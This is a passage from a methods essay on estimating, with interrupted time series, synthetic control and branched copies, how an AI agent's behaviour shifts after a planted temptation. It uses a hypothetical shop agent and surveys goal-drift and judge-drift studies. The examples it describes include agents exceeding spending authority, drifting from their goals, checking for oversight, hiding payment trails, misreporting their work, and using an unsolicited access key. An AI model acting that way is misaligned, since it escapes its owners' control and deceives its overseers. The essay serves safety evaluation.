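# Interrupted time series and synthetic control analysis of an AI agent's behavior around an injected temptation

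## The question: what would the agent have done without the temptation?

Interrupted time series analysis and synthetic control are statistical methods for estimating the effect of a change on a single person, region or system when no unchanged copy exists for comparison. Economists, political scientists and medical researchers use them to study laws, conflicts and treatments. Researchers can also use them to study AI agents, programs in which a language model acts through tools, reads the results and decides what to do next.

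A run is a continuous period of an agent's operation in which its memory and environment carry over from each step to the next. Some runs last months. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi et al., 2026) describes six agents that operated on the open internet for about twelve weeks. To test whether such an agent stays within its limits, an experimenter can plant a temptation, which is an opportunity for the agent to gain something by breaking a rule or exceeding its authority. The injection is the moment the temptation enters the run, and the baseline period is everything before it.

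Suppose an agent runs an online shop for 60 days. It orders stock, sets prices and answers customers, and it needs the owner's approval for spending above a fixed limit. Between day 40 and day 41, it receives a message that exposes a supplier's credit account, which the agent has no right to use. The experimenter records the number of unapproved spending decisions per 100 actions each day. The count covers any commitment of money without the required approval, whoever's money it is. If it covered only the supplier's account, it would necessarily be zero before the message.

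### Why a before-and-after difference is not yet an effect

Suppose the rate averages 2.0 over the 40 days before the message and 5.0 over the 20 days after it. The message may not account for the whole difference of 3.0, because the rate may already have been rising. If it had climbed by 0.05 a day, from 1.0 at the start to 3.0 on day 40, perhaps because the agent's memory was filling up with its own earlier shortcuts, the same trend would have produced an average of about 3.5 over the last 20 days without the message. Only 1.5 of the 3.0 would then be attributable to the message. Gradual change that the injection did not cause is called drift. Drift can also hide an effect. If the rate had been falling toward zero and then held at 2.0 after the message, the two averages might be equal even though the message had a large effect.

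Masumori and colleagues ran into this problem in a real run. In late April they deleted an instruction not to pursue self-preservation, removed a habit of staying silent when idle, and told the agents they were artificial life. The number of messages the agents sent on their own initiative rose steeply afterward. But the team had made several other changes during the run, and concluded that it could not cleanly separate the effect of the new wording from behavior that emerged by itself.

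A definition of the effect has to name the missing quantity. Let $Y_t(1)$ be the outcome on day $t$ with the injection, and $Y_t(0)$ the outcome that the same agent would have had on the same day without it. The second quantity is the counterfactual. The effect on day $t$ is

$$\tau_t = Y_t(1) - Y_t(0), \qquad t = 41, \dots, 60.$$

If the shop's rate on day 50 is 5.0 and it would have been 3.5 without the message, the effect on that day is 1.5. The experimenter can measure the 5.0 but not the 3.5, because day 50 happens only once, after the agent has read the message. A longer log or a better instrument would not change this. Before the injection, the rates with and without the message are equal, provided that the agent did not anticipate it, so the first 40 days show how the agent behaves untempted. Every method for a single run uses those days in some way to estimate what the later rate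 would have been without the message.

The effect defined here is the effect of the whole message. Part of it may come from surprise or from the interruption itself. For example, an agent might spend more carelessly after any unexpected message about a supplier. To isolate the effect of the temptation, the experimenter would also need a neutral injection, which is a message of similar form that offers the agent nothing to gain by misbehaving.

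### Copying the agent and continuing twice

Researchers can come closest to observing both outcomes by copying the agent and its environment at the moment of injection, then running one copy with the change and the other without it. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* with an agent that carries out household tasks in a text-based world. Partway through a task, they replaced what the agent saw with an observation from two actions earlier. They then branched the run from a single state. In one branch the agent took a fresh look at its surroundings, and in the other it continued without one. Both branches had the same history, model and settings, so the researchers could attribute a difference in outcome to the fresh look.

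Over 106 tasks, the fresh look turned 17 failures into successes and 10 successes into failures. The net gain was 6.6 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from −2.8 to 16.0. Separate groups of runs would have yielded only this average, which makes the fresh look seem to have had little effect. An average could also hide the effects of a temptation, which might make some runs worse and others more cautious.

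*SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for coding agents built on the same principle. Its software saves the agent's history, workspace, tools and settings, restores them twice, and introduces a change into one of the two continuations, such as a collaborator's edit or a revised goal. The researchers preferred this to comparing independent runs, because those may already differ before the change arrives. The strongest system, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 67 percent of the undisturbed continuations and 25 percent of the disturbed ones. The same design could be used with an exposed credit account in place of the collaborator's edit. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety benchmark, is closer in subject. Its branch template starts from a recorded history at a safety-critical decision and substitutes another action, such as a request for approval. However, that comparison concerns what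 would have prevented harm, not whether an opportunity provoked it.

A copy is useful only if it is complete, and completeness is hard to verify. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved an agent environment in 24 states, restored each one, and compared what followed with the original continuation, using a fixed script in place of the language model. The restored snapshots matched the saved ones byte for byte, but the continuations differed from the original in 9 of 24 states when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20 percent of the time. The snapshots had left out the position of the random number stream that determined which tool calls failed. Once the researchers saved and restored that position too, all 24 continuations matched. Comparing copies only with each other would have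 missed the fault, because five copies restored from the same snapshot had matched one another throughout.

An experimenter may be unable to repeat a run exactly when an outside company serves the model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp re-sent three requests to one hosted model, unchanged and with the same random seed, and none of the four replies they could compare came back the same. Four replies are a small sample, but they suggest that a difference between one tempted branch and one untempted branch reflects both chance and the effect of the temptation. The experimenter therefore has to continue each branch several times and compare the two sets of outcomes.

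### Where copying fails

*ReplayRCA* (2026), a protocol for diagnosing agent failures, relies on a deterministic environment. Before changing anything, its software replays every recorded action and confirms that every observation recurs byte for byte. The shop can't be replayed this way because its customers are people, its prices depend on live data, and by day 50 it has shipped goods and paid invoices. Two shops restored from day 40 would also compete for the same customers through the same accounts, and a customer who bought from one would be less likely to buy from the other. The tempted copy could then alter the behavior of the untempted one, which is called spillover.

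*OpenLife* shows how much a long agent run can depend on other people. A stranger bought one agent's book of essays for five dollars. The same agent built a small game largely because somebody asked for one in a forum comment. Another agent accepted an access key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking who had sent it. An experimenter cannot have these strangers act again with no memory of the first time, and restoring an agent's memory does not reverse a payment or retract a published post. Often, too, nobody saved the state on the day that later turned out to matter.

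Simulation partly solves this problem. *SocioVerse2* (2026) can branch an entire simulated society at a chosen step, because its inhabitants are programs that resume with the memories they had. For field studies in the physical world, *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) has the experimenter build a digital representation of the observed state and then fork it. The experimenter learns what the temptation does in the representation, and how far that holds for the real shop depends on how closely the simulated customers behave like real ones. The paper adds that a fork alone does not prove causation, and that a study must still state its controls, repeats and possible confounders.

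### Two methods for a run that nobody can copy

Without a copy of the agent, the analyst has to estimate $Y_t(0)$ from the available data. Interrupted time series uses the agent's own past. The analyst measures the outcome at regular intervals, projects the baseline beyond the injection and compares the projection with what happened. Campbell and Stanley (1963), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, called this design the time-series experiment and noted that much of nineteenth-century physics and biology had used it. If an iron bar keeps its weight for months and loses some after a bath in nitric acid, most people would accept that the acid caused the loss without comparing the bar to a second one. Campbell and Stanley also drew eight possible series, seven of which had the same jump at the moment of the change. They judged the case for an effect to be strong in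 two of the eight and found no case in three. Those three included series that had made similar jumps at other times, when there was no experimental change to explain them.

Box and Tiao (1975), in *Intervention Analysis with Applications to Economic and Environmental Problems*, gave the design a fuller statistical model. They used difference equations to describe both how a change develops over time and the noise around it. They applied the model to smog in Los Angeles and to the consumer price index. Segmented regression is a simpler related method that fits a line whose level and slope may change at a known date.

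Campbell and Stanley considered the main weakness to be what they called history, the possibility that something else happened at about the same time. They remarked that Pavlov's work with dogs would have been far less convincing if he had done it on a busy street corner instead of in a soundproof laboratory. An online shop is more like the street corner, and the openness that prevents copying also makes the projection less trustworthy.

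Synthetic control estimates the counterfactual from other units that did not undergo the intervention. Abadie and Gardeazabal (2003) introduced it in *The Economic Costs of Conflict* to estimate what terrorism had cost the Basque Country. The region's own history was a poor basis for comparison because all of Spain went through a downturn in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when the violence was worst. Spain as a whole was also a poor comparison because it had much less industry and its income per head in the 1960s was about 3,630 dollars, against 5,290 in the Basque Country. Abadie and Gardeazabal therefore combined other Spanish regions, about 85 percent Catalonia and 15 percent Madrid, into a "synthetic" Basque Country with an income per head of about 5,270 dollars. Income per head in the real and synthetic regions followed similar paths until 1975, after which the real region fell behind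 by roughly 10 percent over the 1980s and 1990s.

Researchers have since used the method thousands of times, according to *Synthetic Control Misconceptions* (2026). For the shop, other shops whose agents received no message would take the place of the regions. The analyst would weight these shops, called donors, so that their average tracks the treated shop through day 40. A holiday rush that affects all the shops alike then drops out of the difference between the treated shop and that average, whereas a projection from one shop's past cannot remove it.

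Both estimates rest on an assumption about how the agent would have behaved without the message, which nobody observed. The projection is right only if the baseline pattern would have continued, and the weighted average is right only if the treated shop would have kept its relation to the other shops. An experimenter who can intervene many times within a run can randomize the interventions instead, a design that *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) formalizes, but that isn't possible here because the shop receives only one message.

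### Applications so far

No published study appears to have applied either method in full to a planted temptation. The nearest case among deployed agents is *Form Without Function* (2026), a study of Moltbook, a social network whose members are AI agents. Every agent there fetches and follows a file of instructions every 30 minutes. From archived copies, the researchers identified six changes to the platform's instruction files between late January and early March 2026, none of which was a temptation. They compared activity in the seven days before and after most of the changes. Actions fell by 88 percent after a cap on new agents. Posts rose by 160 percent after a change that both introduced verification challenges and loosened the rules on following other agents. However, comparing averages before and after a change does not show whether activity was already rising or falling, and the comparison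 of posts cannot separate the effect of the verification challenges from that of the looser rules.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) comes closer in its statistics. The study tracked how far language models strayed from an assigned persona during simulated conversations. It allowed the rate of change to shift after the second checkpoint and compared each treated group's later slope with that of conversations without an intervention. Its interventions were reminders meant to hold behavior steady, and it had many conversations, while the shop has one run.

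Researchers have also used interrupted time series and synthetic control to measure how AI affects people's writing. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used both methods to study the wording of people's petitions after the platform added an AI feature, and the two gave consistent results. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) fitted interrupted time series to scientific writing around November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. In 19 of 20 comparisons, the change at that date was larger than at dates the researchers had picked from earlier years as a check. However, the earlier dates often showed change in the same direction. Scientific prose was already drifting, and a simple before-and-after comparison would have counted that drift as an effect of chatbots.

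## Choosing what to measure and how often

The count of purchases on the supplier's credit account is necessarily zero before the message, so the first 40 days cannot help predict the later ones. No prediction is needed, because if the message is the agent's only route to the account, the count would have stayed at zero without it. Every purchase after day 40 is then an effect of the message. The experimenter should simply report whether the agent used the account, when, how often and for how much.

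Time series methods only work for behavior that was possible both before and after the injection. An agent might leave the account alone but grow careless about the owner's spending limit, or it might use the account and then write less honest reports. For the shop, an experimenter could record the following every day.

| Behavior | Possible measure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Other rule-breaking | Unapproved spending decisions per 100 actions | Often rare |
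| Checking for oversight | Looks at the approval log per 100 actions | Agents also check for innocent reasons |
| Tool choice | Share of payments made by the method that leaves the thinnest record | Suppliers may dictate the method |
| Honesty of reports | Share of statements in the daily report that the log contradicts | Somebody has to judge each statement |
| Effort on the task | Share of customer messages answered within an hour | Depends on how many customers write |

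*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) gave coding agents a rule to follow while they built software over many steps, and tracked which rules they broke over time. An agent can break such a rule at any step, so the record would cover behavior both before and after a temptation planted partway through.

For broader descriptions of conduct, *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) offers a vocabulary of 10 actions, such as planning and evaluating, divided into 46 sub-actions and 120 fine categories. Coarse labels are much more reliable than fine ones. When two people labeled the same 90 passages, their agreement was 0.81 for actions, 0.44 for sub-actions and 0.27 for fine categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The mix of labels also depends on the work. In one run that hit several dead ends, 22 of 53 labels were reasoning,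 compared with 9 of 33 in a run that went smoothly. A harder batch of orders after day 40 could therefore change the mix even without any temptation.

### Current state or running total

Researchers who study goal drift, an agent's departure from the goal in its instructions, have used both cumulative measures and measures of the current state. (Goal drift can have any cause, including a temptation, whereas plain "drift" here means change that the injection did not cause.) Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, had agents manage a simulated investment fund. The instructions set one goal, such as maximizing profit, while news articles and emails pushed toward another, such as cutting emissions. Their main score was

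$$GD_{\text{actions}} = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e),$$

where $\phi_e$ is the share of the available budget that the pressured agent had put into stocks that served its goal, and $\phi_b$ is the same share in a separate run without pressure. If the shares are 60 and 80 percent, the score is 0.2. Arike and colleagues averaged over 20 random seeds, and all four models they tested, the strongest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet, drifted to some degree.

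Two features of this score would cause trouble in a time series. First, it cannot fall below zero, so chance variation no longer averages out. If one pressured run invests 5 points more than its comparison and another invests 5 points less, the scores are 0 and 0.05, and their average suggests goal drift where there was none. Second, the score is cumulative, because each step's value uses everything invested up to then. Suppose the shop's violation rate is 2 per 100 actions through day 40 and 5 from day 41 onward. The average since the start of the run is only 2.07 on day 41 and rises slowly to 3.0 by day 60, so an analyst could mistake an abrupt jump of 3 for a gradual rise of 1. A running total would also turn a one-day lapse into a permanent rise.

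Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, kept the simulated fund but replaced the cumulative score with one for the current state, so that an agent could recover to zero after a lapse:

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\,\frac{\text{aligned}_t - \text{misaligned}_t}{\text{total budget}_t}.$$

Here "aligned" is the money in stocks that serve the goal at step $t$, and "misaligned" is the money in stocks that work against it. An agent with all its money in aligned stocks scores 0, one with all its money in misaligned stocks scores 1, and one with 75% in aligned stocks and 25% in misaligned stocks scores 0.25. If the total includes uninvested money, the score equals the misaligned share plus half the idle share. An agent that holds only cash then scores 0.5, the same as one that splits its money evenly between aligned and misaligned stocks, so an analyst should also plot the misaligned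 and idle shares separately.

A measure of the environment's state can still reflect earlier decisions. When the goal changed partway through the simulation, several models put their new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the old ones. Their scores stayed high because of those earlier purchases. To see when decisions change, the analyst needs to measure each period's decisions separately, such as by the share of each quarter's purchases that serve the goal.

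When the simulated agents could not invest in a quarter, Menon and colleagues carried forward the score from the last quarter in which they did. This does little harm when comparing averages over several runs, but it makes a single series look smoother than it is. Suppose a score is 0.1 in quarter 10, the experimenter injects a temptation at the start of quarter 11, the agent is inactive until quarter 13, and the score is then 0.4. The filled series is 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4. The first two values after the injection describe behavior before it, so the change appears two quarters late. Repeated values also make the dataset look larger than it is. If every measurement appears twice, a standard error that treats all the values as independent is about 30 percent too small. The analyst should leave inactive periods blank.

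### A baseline of zeros

Menon and colleagues tested eight configurations of models from 2024 and 2025 over 30 steps with 10 random seeds. Under ordinary pressure, all except GPT-4o-mini stayed at zero goal drift, apart from minor fluctuations. A well-behaved agent should also have a baseline near zero on any measure of serious misconduct.

Such a baseline does not prove that the agent would resist a temptation. When the researchers had other models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted for 30 steps, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, although both had shown no drift before. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the goal.

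When the baseline is 40 zeros, no method can detect an improvement, and regression is poorly suited to measuring a worsening. An ordinary least-squares line through the zeros is flat, with no scatter around it. Projected past day 40 from the baseline alone, it predicts exactly zero with no margin of error, so a single violation on day 53 would be impossible under the model. Count models usually estimate the logarithm of the expected count, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the software typically reports an enormous ratio with an even larger uncertainty.

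It is better to report the counts with exact intervals. If an agent takes $n$ independent actions without a violation, the exact upper 95 percent limit on its violation rate is

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

At 100 actions a day, the shop's baseline contains 4,000 actions. If none are violations, the upper limit on the violation rate is about 0.075 per 100 actions. At that rate, an untempted agent would commit 1.5 violations on average over the 2,000 actions of the last 20 days, so one or two violations in that period are weak evidence of a change. A more direct test is to calculate how likely it is that all the violations would fall in the last 20 of the 60 days if nothing changed. Each has a one-in-three chance of doing so, which makes the probability 0.11 for two violations and 0.04 for three. This calculation assumes that the rate had no trend and that the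 violations are independent, so three purchases that follow from one bad plan should count as one event.

Measuring rare events takes a lot of data. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calculates that distinguishing a misconduct rate of 0.4 percent from one of 0.9 percent takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model. The shop would have too few actions after the injection to reach that number, even if every action were independent.

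The alternative is to measure a precursor, a milder and more frequent behavior that tends to come before the violation. The shop's agent might ask whether a limit applies, split an order into parts just below the limit, or attempt a payment that the system refuses. If the precursor occurs several times a day, the analyst has a baseline with ordinary variation. This approach also assumes that more of the precursor means a greater risk of the violation, and the experimenter should check that assumption in other runs before relying on it.

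A finer scale does not help if nearly all the scores fall at one end. Kaplan trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful, and compared its answers with those of a copy trained on correct advice. When both models reasoned before answering, neither a yes-or-no classifier nor a judge with a seven-point scale could tell them apart on questions about self-interest, and 97 percent of the comparison model's replies got the top score. With reasoning switched off, the model trained on harmful advice gave the acceptable answer 30 percentage points less often than the comparison model. An experimenter should therefore choose tasks on which the agent is neither always good nor always bad. The experimenter also has to keep the reasoning setting fixed throughout the run, because the comparison model's rate of acceptable answers rose from 84 to 97 percent as its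 reasoning allowance grew from zero to 4,096 tokens.

### Steps, tokens, hours or days

The time unit should match whatever is likely to change the behavior. If an agent changes because its context fills up, tokens are a natural unit. Arike and colleagues followed agents over more than 100,000 tokens and linked goal drift to a growing tendency to repeat patterns deeper into the context. If customers and suppliers drive the behavior, days or weeks fit better. Steps correspond well to opportunities to break a rule, but the agent controls how fast they pass. If the message makes the shop's agent twice as active, 20 days contain 4,000 steps instead of 2,000, and the same daily rise looks half as steep per step. Calendar time avoids this problem, so the analyst should use it for the main analysis unless there is a strong reason not to, and check whether the result also holds per step.

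The injection should fall on a boundary between time units, because a day that mixes data from before and after it can't be assigned to either period. Researchers who use existing records cannot arrange this. *Temporal changes in auditory adverse event reporting*, a study of reports about hearing problems after vaccination, used calendar quarters, and the first Covid vaccine was authorized near the end of one. The researchers moved the assumed date to each of the next two quarters, and the rise remained significant.

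Shorter time units produce more points, but each point rests on fewer events. *A knowledge translation tool improved osteoporosis disease management in primary care* used two-week periods instead of four-week ones, which gave it 26 points on each side of its intervention. *The development, implementation and evaluation of clinical pathways*, a plan for evaluating the care of lung patients in Saskatchewan, used months for most outcomes and allowed for quarters or half-years where monthly numbers would be small. At 100 actions a day and 2 violations per 100 actions, an hourly series for the shop would average 0.08 violations per point and consist almost entirely of zeros. The 960 hourly points from 40 days would also hold less than 24 times as much information as the 40 daily points, because neighboring hours tend to resemble each other, a property called serial dependence.

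### Counts and rates

If the shop's orders double, a count of violations will probably double too, though the agent is no less careful than before. A rate corrects for this. In a count model the analyst does the same by adding the logarithm of total activity as a fixed term, called an offset:

$$\log E[C_t] = \log N_t + \eta_t,$$

where $C_t$ is the number of violations in period $t$, $N_t$ is the number of actions, and $\eta_t$ contains the level and slope that the analyst wants to estimate. Dividing by $N_t$ first and fitting a straight line is simpler, but it gives a day with 10 actions the same weight as a day with 200.

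The hearing study fitted a straight-line model and several count models, and all of them showed an immediate rise in the reporting rate after the authorization. The count models differed in precision. A quasi-Poisson model estimated a 7.1-fold rise (95 percent interval 1.6 to 31.3), while a negative binomial model estimated a 5.6-fold rise (3.3 to 9.6). Both allow counts to vary more than chance alone would produce, but they make different assumptions about how that variation grows with the count. An analyst who tries several models should report all of them.

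A rate can also mislead, because the temptation may change the denominator. If the message leads the agent to check stock levels 50 more times a day, violations per 100 actions fall even if the agent commits as many violations as before. Violations per 100 spending decisions would be less affected by the extra checks. The experimenter should publish the counts of violations and actions as separate series alongside the rate.

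### How many points on each side

Published rules of thumb for the number of time points differ widely. *Evaluating the impact of the National Health Insurance Fund oncology benefits package* cites one authority that sets the minimum at three points on each side of the intervention and another that sets it at 50 in total, and adds that there is no formal basis for choosing. The osteoporosis study cites 20 on each side. *The performance of interrupted time series designs*, which tested the method by simulation, concludes that a few points can be enough, but that non-linear trends and multiple interventions make the analysis difficult. A long agent run may well have both.

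The number of measurement periods required depends on the size of the effect, the noise and the serial dependence. Linden (2025), in *A Comprehensive Simulation Study to Evaluate the Effect Size and Study Length*, simulated series of 10 to 100 periods. Effects had to be larger to reach significance when the series was shorter, the serial dependence was stronger, or the intervention was away from the middle of the series.

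A rough calculation for the shop shows what this means. To be detectable 80 percent of the time at the usual 5 percent significance level, an effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors in size. Suppose the daily rate scatters around its trend with a standard deviation of 1.0 and the days are independent. With 40 days before the message and 20 after, and no trend on either side, the smallest detectable jump is

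$$2.8 \times 1.0 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{40} + \tfrac{1}{20}} \approx 0.77.$$

This doubles to about 1.5 if the analyst also estimates a slope on each side, because a fitted line is least certain at its ends, where the two lines meet. If the correlation between one day and the next is 0.4, it grows to roughly 2.3. The effect in the shop example was 1.5, so 60 days would be barely enough in the favorable case and too few in the realistic one. Moving the message to day 30 would only lower the 1.5 to about 1.45.

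A simulation gives a more reliable answer and can include any feature of the real baseline. The Saskatchewan researchers estimated the level, trend and noise from two years of existing data and assumed a correlation of 0.4 or 0.8 between neighboring months. They then varied the number of later points from 6 to 30 to find the smallest change in slope that they would detect at least 80 percent of the time. They settled on 36 points on each side for most outcomes. *Simulation-based power and sample size calculation for designing interrupted time series analyses* does the same for counts. An experimenter who controls when the temptation is injected can run such a simulation on the baseline and postpone the injection if the baseline is still too short. Without this step, a null result is hard to interpret, because a non-significant result from a study with too little data does not show that there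 was no effect (*Sample size requirements to evaluate policies in addiction research*).

### When the judge changes

Many of these outcomes, such as the honesty of a report, can only be scored by reading the log. Researchers usually have another language model, called a judge, do this. If the judge changes during the run, the scores can jump even when the agent's behavior stays the same. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared judges on fixed sets of answers and found that upgrading the judge does not reliably improve its judgments.

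In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three judge models score the same research proposals. The newer Qwen was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The newer Gemma seemed stricter, though on the broader set of proposals the difference could have been chance. The newer Mistral gave 93 percent of the proposals the same score while writing a specific justification for each. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version changes in essay scoring and likewise found that the direction and size of the shift varied, even within one model family. An analyst therefore can't correct for a judge update by assuming that newer judges are stricter.

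To avoid this problem, the experimenter should produce the scores used in the analysis only after the run ends. One frozen version of the judge, preferably one whose weights the experimenter holds, should score the entire log in shuffled order with dates removed. A judge's scores may drift during a long session, or a provider may update the model partway through, and either could produce a break in the series if the log were scored in date order. Shuffling spreads these changes as noise across the periods before and after the injection. The experimenter should also remove the planted message from what the judge reads, since a judge that sees the temptation may score ordinary behavior as misconduct.

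Experimenters who have to score live, for instance to stop a dangerous run, can mix in a fixed set of examples that people have already labeled. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) has the current judge rescore these examples at regular intervals. The agent cannot affect them, so if their scores change, the judge has changed. In 60 simulated streams containing a real, unannounced version change, the method detected the change every time and never attributed it to the system under test. Repeating a significance test after every new observation, a common practice, raised false alarms in 75 percent of streams in which nothing had changed.

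A frozen judge still makes mistakes, and Kaplan shows how to check whether they matter. In the null test, every model answers every question twice, and the analyst compares the two sets of answers as though they came from different models. Because both sets come from the same model, the true difference is zero. On self-interest, 2 of 40 comparisons gave a 95 percent interval that excluded zero, as many as expected by chance. When the judge scored 600 replies again, 98.5 percent got the same label, so most of the noise came from the models' own randomness and a better judge would hardly have helped. Kaplan states the instrument's resolution as 2.8 standard errors, the multiple used above. With 30 questions per topic, each in six wordings, the resolution was about 3 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model and topic. When a comparison shows no change, Kaplan also reports how large a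 change it could have missed.

Only part of this procedure works for a single run. The analyst can score the shop's log twice and state a resolution, but cannot repeat day 12 to see how much the agent's behavior varies by chance, and has to estimate that variation from the scatter of the baseline. Kaplan also found that the same unmodified model's scores differed by up to about 3 points between servers, which is a reason to keep the agent on the same infrastructure for the whole run.

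Constant biases in a judge largely cancel when the analyst compares periods, as Kaplan argues, so the judge need not be more capable than the agent. The comparison fails if the judge can't recognize any of the change, or if its errors depend on a feature that the injection altered. For example, if the agent starts to write longer justifications after day 40 and the judge scores longer justifications higher, the judge's bias will differ between the two periods.

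### Composite drift indices

One option is to combine many behaviors into a single number. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes an Agent Stability Index with 12 components in four groups: consistency of responses (30 percent of the total), tool use (25 percent), coordination between agents (25 percent) and behavioral boundaries (20 percent). Each component runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect stability. The index covers rolling windows of 50 interactions and triggers an alert when it stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

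*Agent Drift* reports that task success fell from 87 to 51 percent in drifting systems. However, Rath simulated all 847 workflows and took the correct answers from the simulation's own settings. The paper's list of limitations says the data came from enterprise applications, but its methods section describes only simulations. The paper's figures therefore follow from assumptions about how agents drift, and are not evidence that real agents drift or that the paper's index would detect it.

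The index would also be a poor measure of how an agent responds to a planted temptation. If the three tool-use components all fell from perfect to zero and nothing else changed, the index would be exactly 0.75, which does not trigger the alarm. A rolling window that straddles the injection mixes tempted and untempted behavior, so an abrupt change appears as a gradual one over 50 interactions. Several components, such as response length and tool-call order, register any change, good or bad, so an agent that became more careful after the message would look less stable.

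In Kaplan's preliminary experiment, averaging across behaviors hid a large change in one of them. A model trained on harmful advice gave acceptable answers 2.6 points less often across seven kinds of behavior together, which was within the noise, but about 18 points less often on self-interest alone. Even when an index does change, it doesn't identify the cause. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes an agent that has lost its goal from one that still has the goal but has lost track of which object it concerns, and notes that an aggregate drift score cannot separate the two. For the shop, the experimenter would do better to name one behavior as the main outcome before sending the message, and to report the others separately.

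## Fitting a segmented regression

A segmented regression lets the level and slope of a line change at the injection. For the shop, the model is

$$Y_t = b_0 + b_1 t + b_2 D_t + b_3 (t-40) D_t + e_t.$$

Here $Y_t$ is the number of violations per 100 actions on day $t$, $D_t$ is 0 through day 40 and 1 from day 41 on, and $e_t$ is the day's random variation around the line. The coefficients have the following meanings:

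- $b_0$ is the level of the line at the start of the run.
- $b_1$ is the baseline slope, the amount by which the rate changes each day before the message.
- $b_2$ is the level change, the jump at the injection.
- $b_3$ is the slope change, the difference between the daily change after the message and the daily change before it. The slope after the message is therefore $b_1 + b_3$.

Wagner, Soumerai and colleagues (2002), in *Segmented regression analysis of interrupted time series studies in medication use research*, explained this form of the model for studies of prescription drugs. The counterfactual is the baseline line continued past day 40, which the analyst gets by removing the two terms that contain $D_t$. The effect on day $t$ is what those terms add:

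$$\tau_t = b_2 + b_3 (t - 40).$$

Suppose the fitted values are $b_0 = 2.0$, $b_1 = 0.05$, $b_2 = 1.5$ and $b_3 = -0.05$. The drift is the same as in the earlier example, but the rate starts one violation higher. It climbs to 4.0 by day 40 and averages 3.025 over the baseline. After the message, $b_1$ and $b_3$ cancel, so the rate stays at 5.5 every day. The raw difference between the averages before and after the message is 2.475. If the baseline trend had continued, the last 20 days would have averaged 4.525, which is 1.5 above the baseline average. The message accounts for the remaining 0.975.

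| Day | Rate without the message | Rate with the message | Effect | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 4.05 | 5.50 | 1.45 | 0.4 to 2.5 |
| 50 | 4.50 | 5.50 | 1.00 | 0.0 to 2.0 |
| 60 | 5.00 | 5.50 | 0.50 | −0.9 to 1.9 |
| Average, 41 to 60 | 4.525 | 5.50 | 0.975 | 0.0 to 1.9 |

These intervals assume that the daily rates scatter around the lines with a standard deviation of 1.0 and that the days are independent. If part of each day's error carries over to the next, as in the model used in *Evaluation of statistical methods used in the analysis of interrupted time series*, the correct intervals are wider.

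The effect shrinks by 0.05 a day, because the shop's rate jumps to 5.5 and stays there, while without the temptation it would have kept rising toward the same level. The effect would look lasting in a plot of the raw data, which would show only the observed rate.

### Why the level change is a poor summary

The level change is the gap between the two lines at a single moment. Reporting only $b_2 = 1.5$ would overstate the shop's average effect by about half. At 100 actions a day, a constant effect of 1.5 would mean 30 extra violations over the 20 days, while the model implies 19.5. If $b_3$ were +0.05 instead of −0.05, the level change would still be 1.5, but the average effect would be 2.025. The slope change alone can also mislead, because −0.05 looks like an improvement even though the agent broke more rules on every day of the experiment than it would have without the message.

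It is more informative to report the effect on dates chosen in advance, or the average effect over a fixed period. Wagner and colleagues took the first approach with data from New Hampshire, where Medicaid began to limit patients to three paid prescriptions a month. Six months later, patients were receiving 2.8 prescriptions a month, 46 percent below the 5.2 projected without the limit. The corresponding effect for the shop on day 50 is an increase of 1.0 over the projected 4.5, or 22 percent.

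The formula shouldn't be used beyond the last day of data. It puts the shop's effect at zero on day 70 and below zero after that, which would mean the temptation eventually made the agent more careful. Wagner and colleagues caution that a straight line often fits only over short intervals.

Another mistake is to multiply $b_3$ by $t$ instead of by $t - 40$. The fitted lines are the same, but the coefficient on $D_t$ then measures the gap between the lines at day 0, with the later line extended backward through the baseline. For the shop, that gap would be $1.5 + 40 \times 0.05 = 3.5$.

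*Interpretation of coefficients in segmented regression for interrupted time series analyses* (Wang, Nonzee and colleagues, 2025) compared the two versions on hospital admissions for acute coronary episodes in Sicily, before and after Italy banned smoking in indoor public places. The immediate drop was 0.25 per 1,000 people, with a p-value of 0.002. In the other version, the coefficient on $D_t$ was −0.29 with a p-value of 0.18, so a reader who took it for the immediate effect would have found no clear evidence of one. The gap can be much larger when the slopes differ. In a simulated example from the marginaleffects software guide *Interrupted Times Series*, the coefficient is −17.6, but the effect on the day of the intervention is about +1,014.

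The error is common. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016), a widely used tutorial, contained it until a corrigendum (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2020) gave the centered equation. *Design and statistical analysis reporting among interrupted time series studies* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 153 drug studies from 2021. Only 60 reported their equation and interpreted its coefficients, and 15 of those misread the level change in this way. An analyst can avoid the problem by having the software predict the rate for the same day with the message switched on and off, then subtracting, which gives the same answer with either version of the equation.

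### The shape of the response

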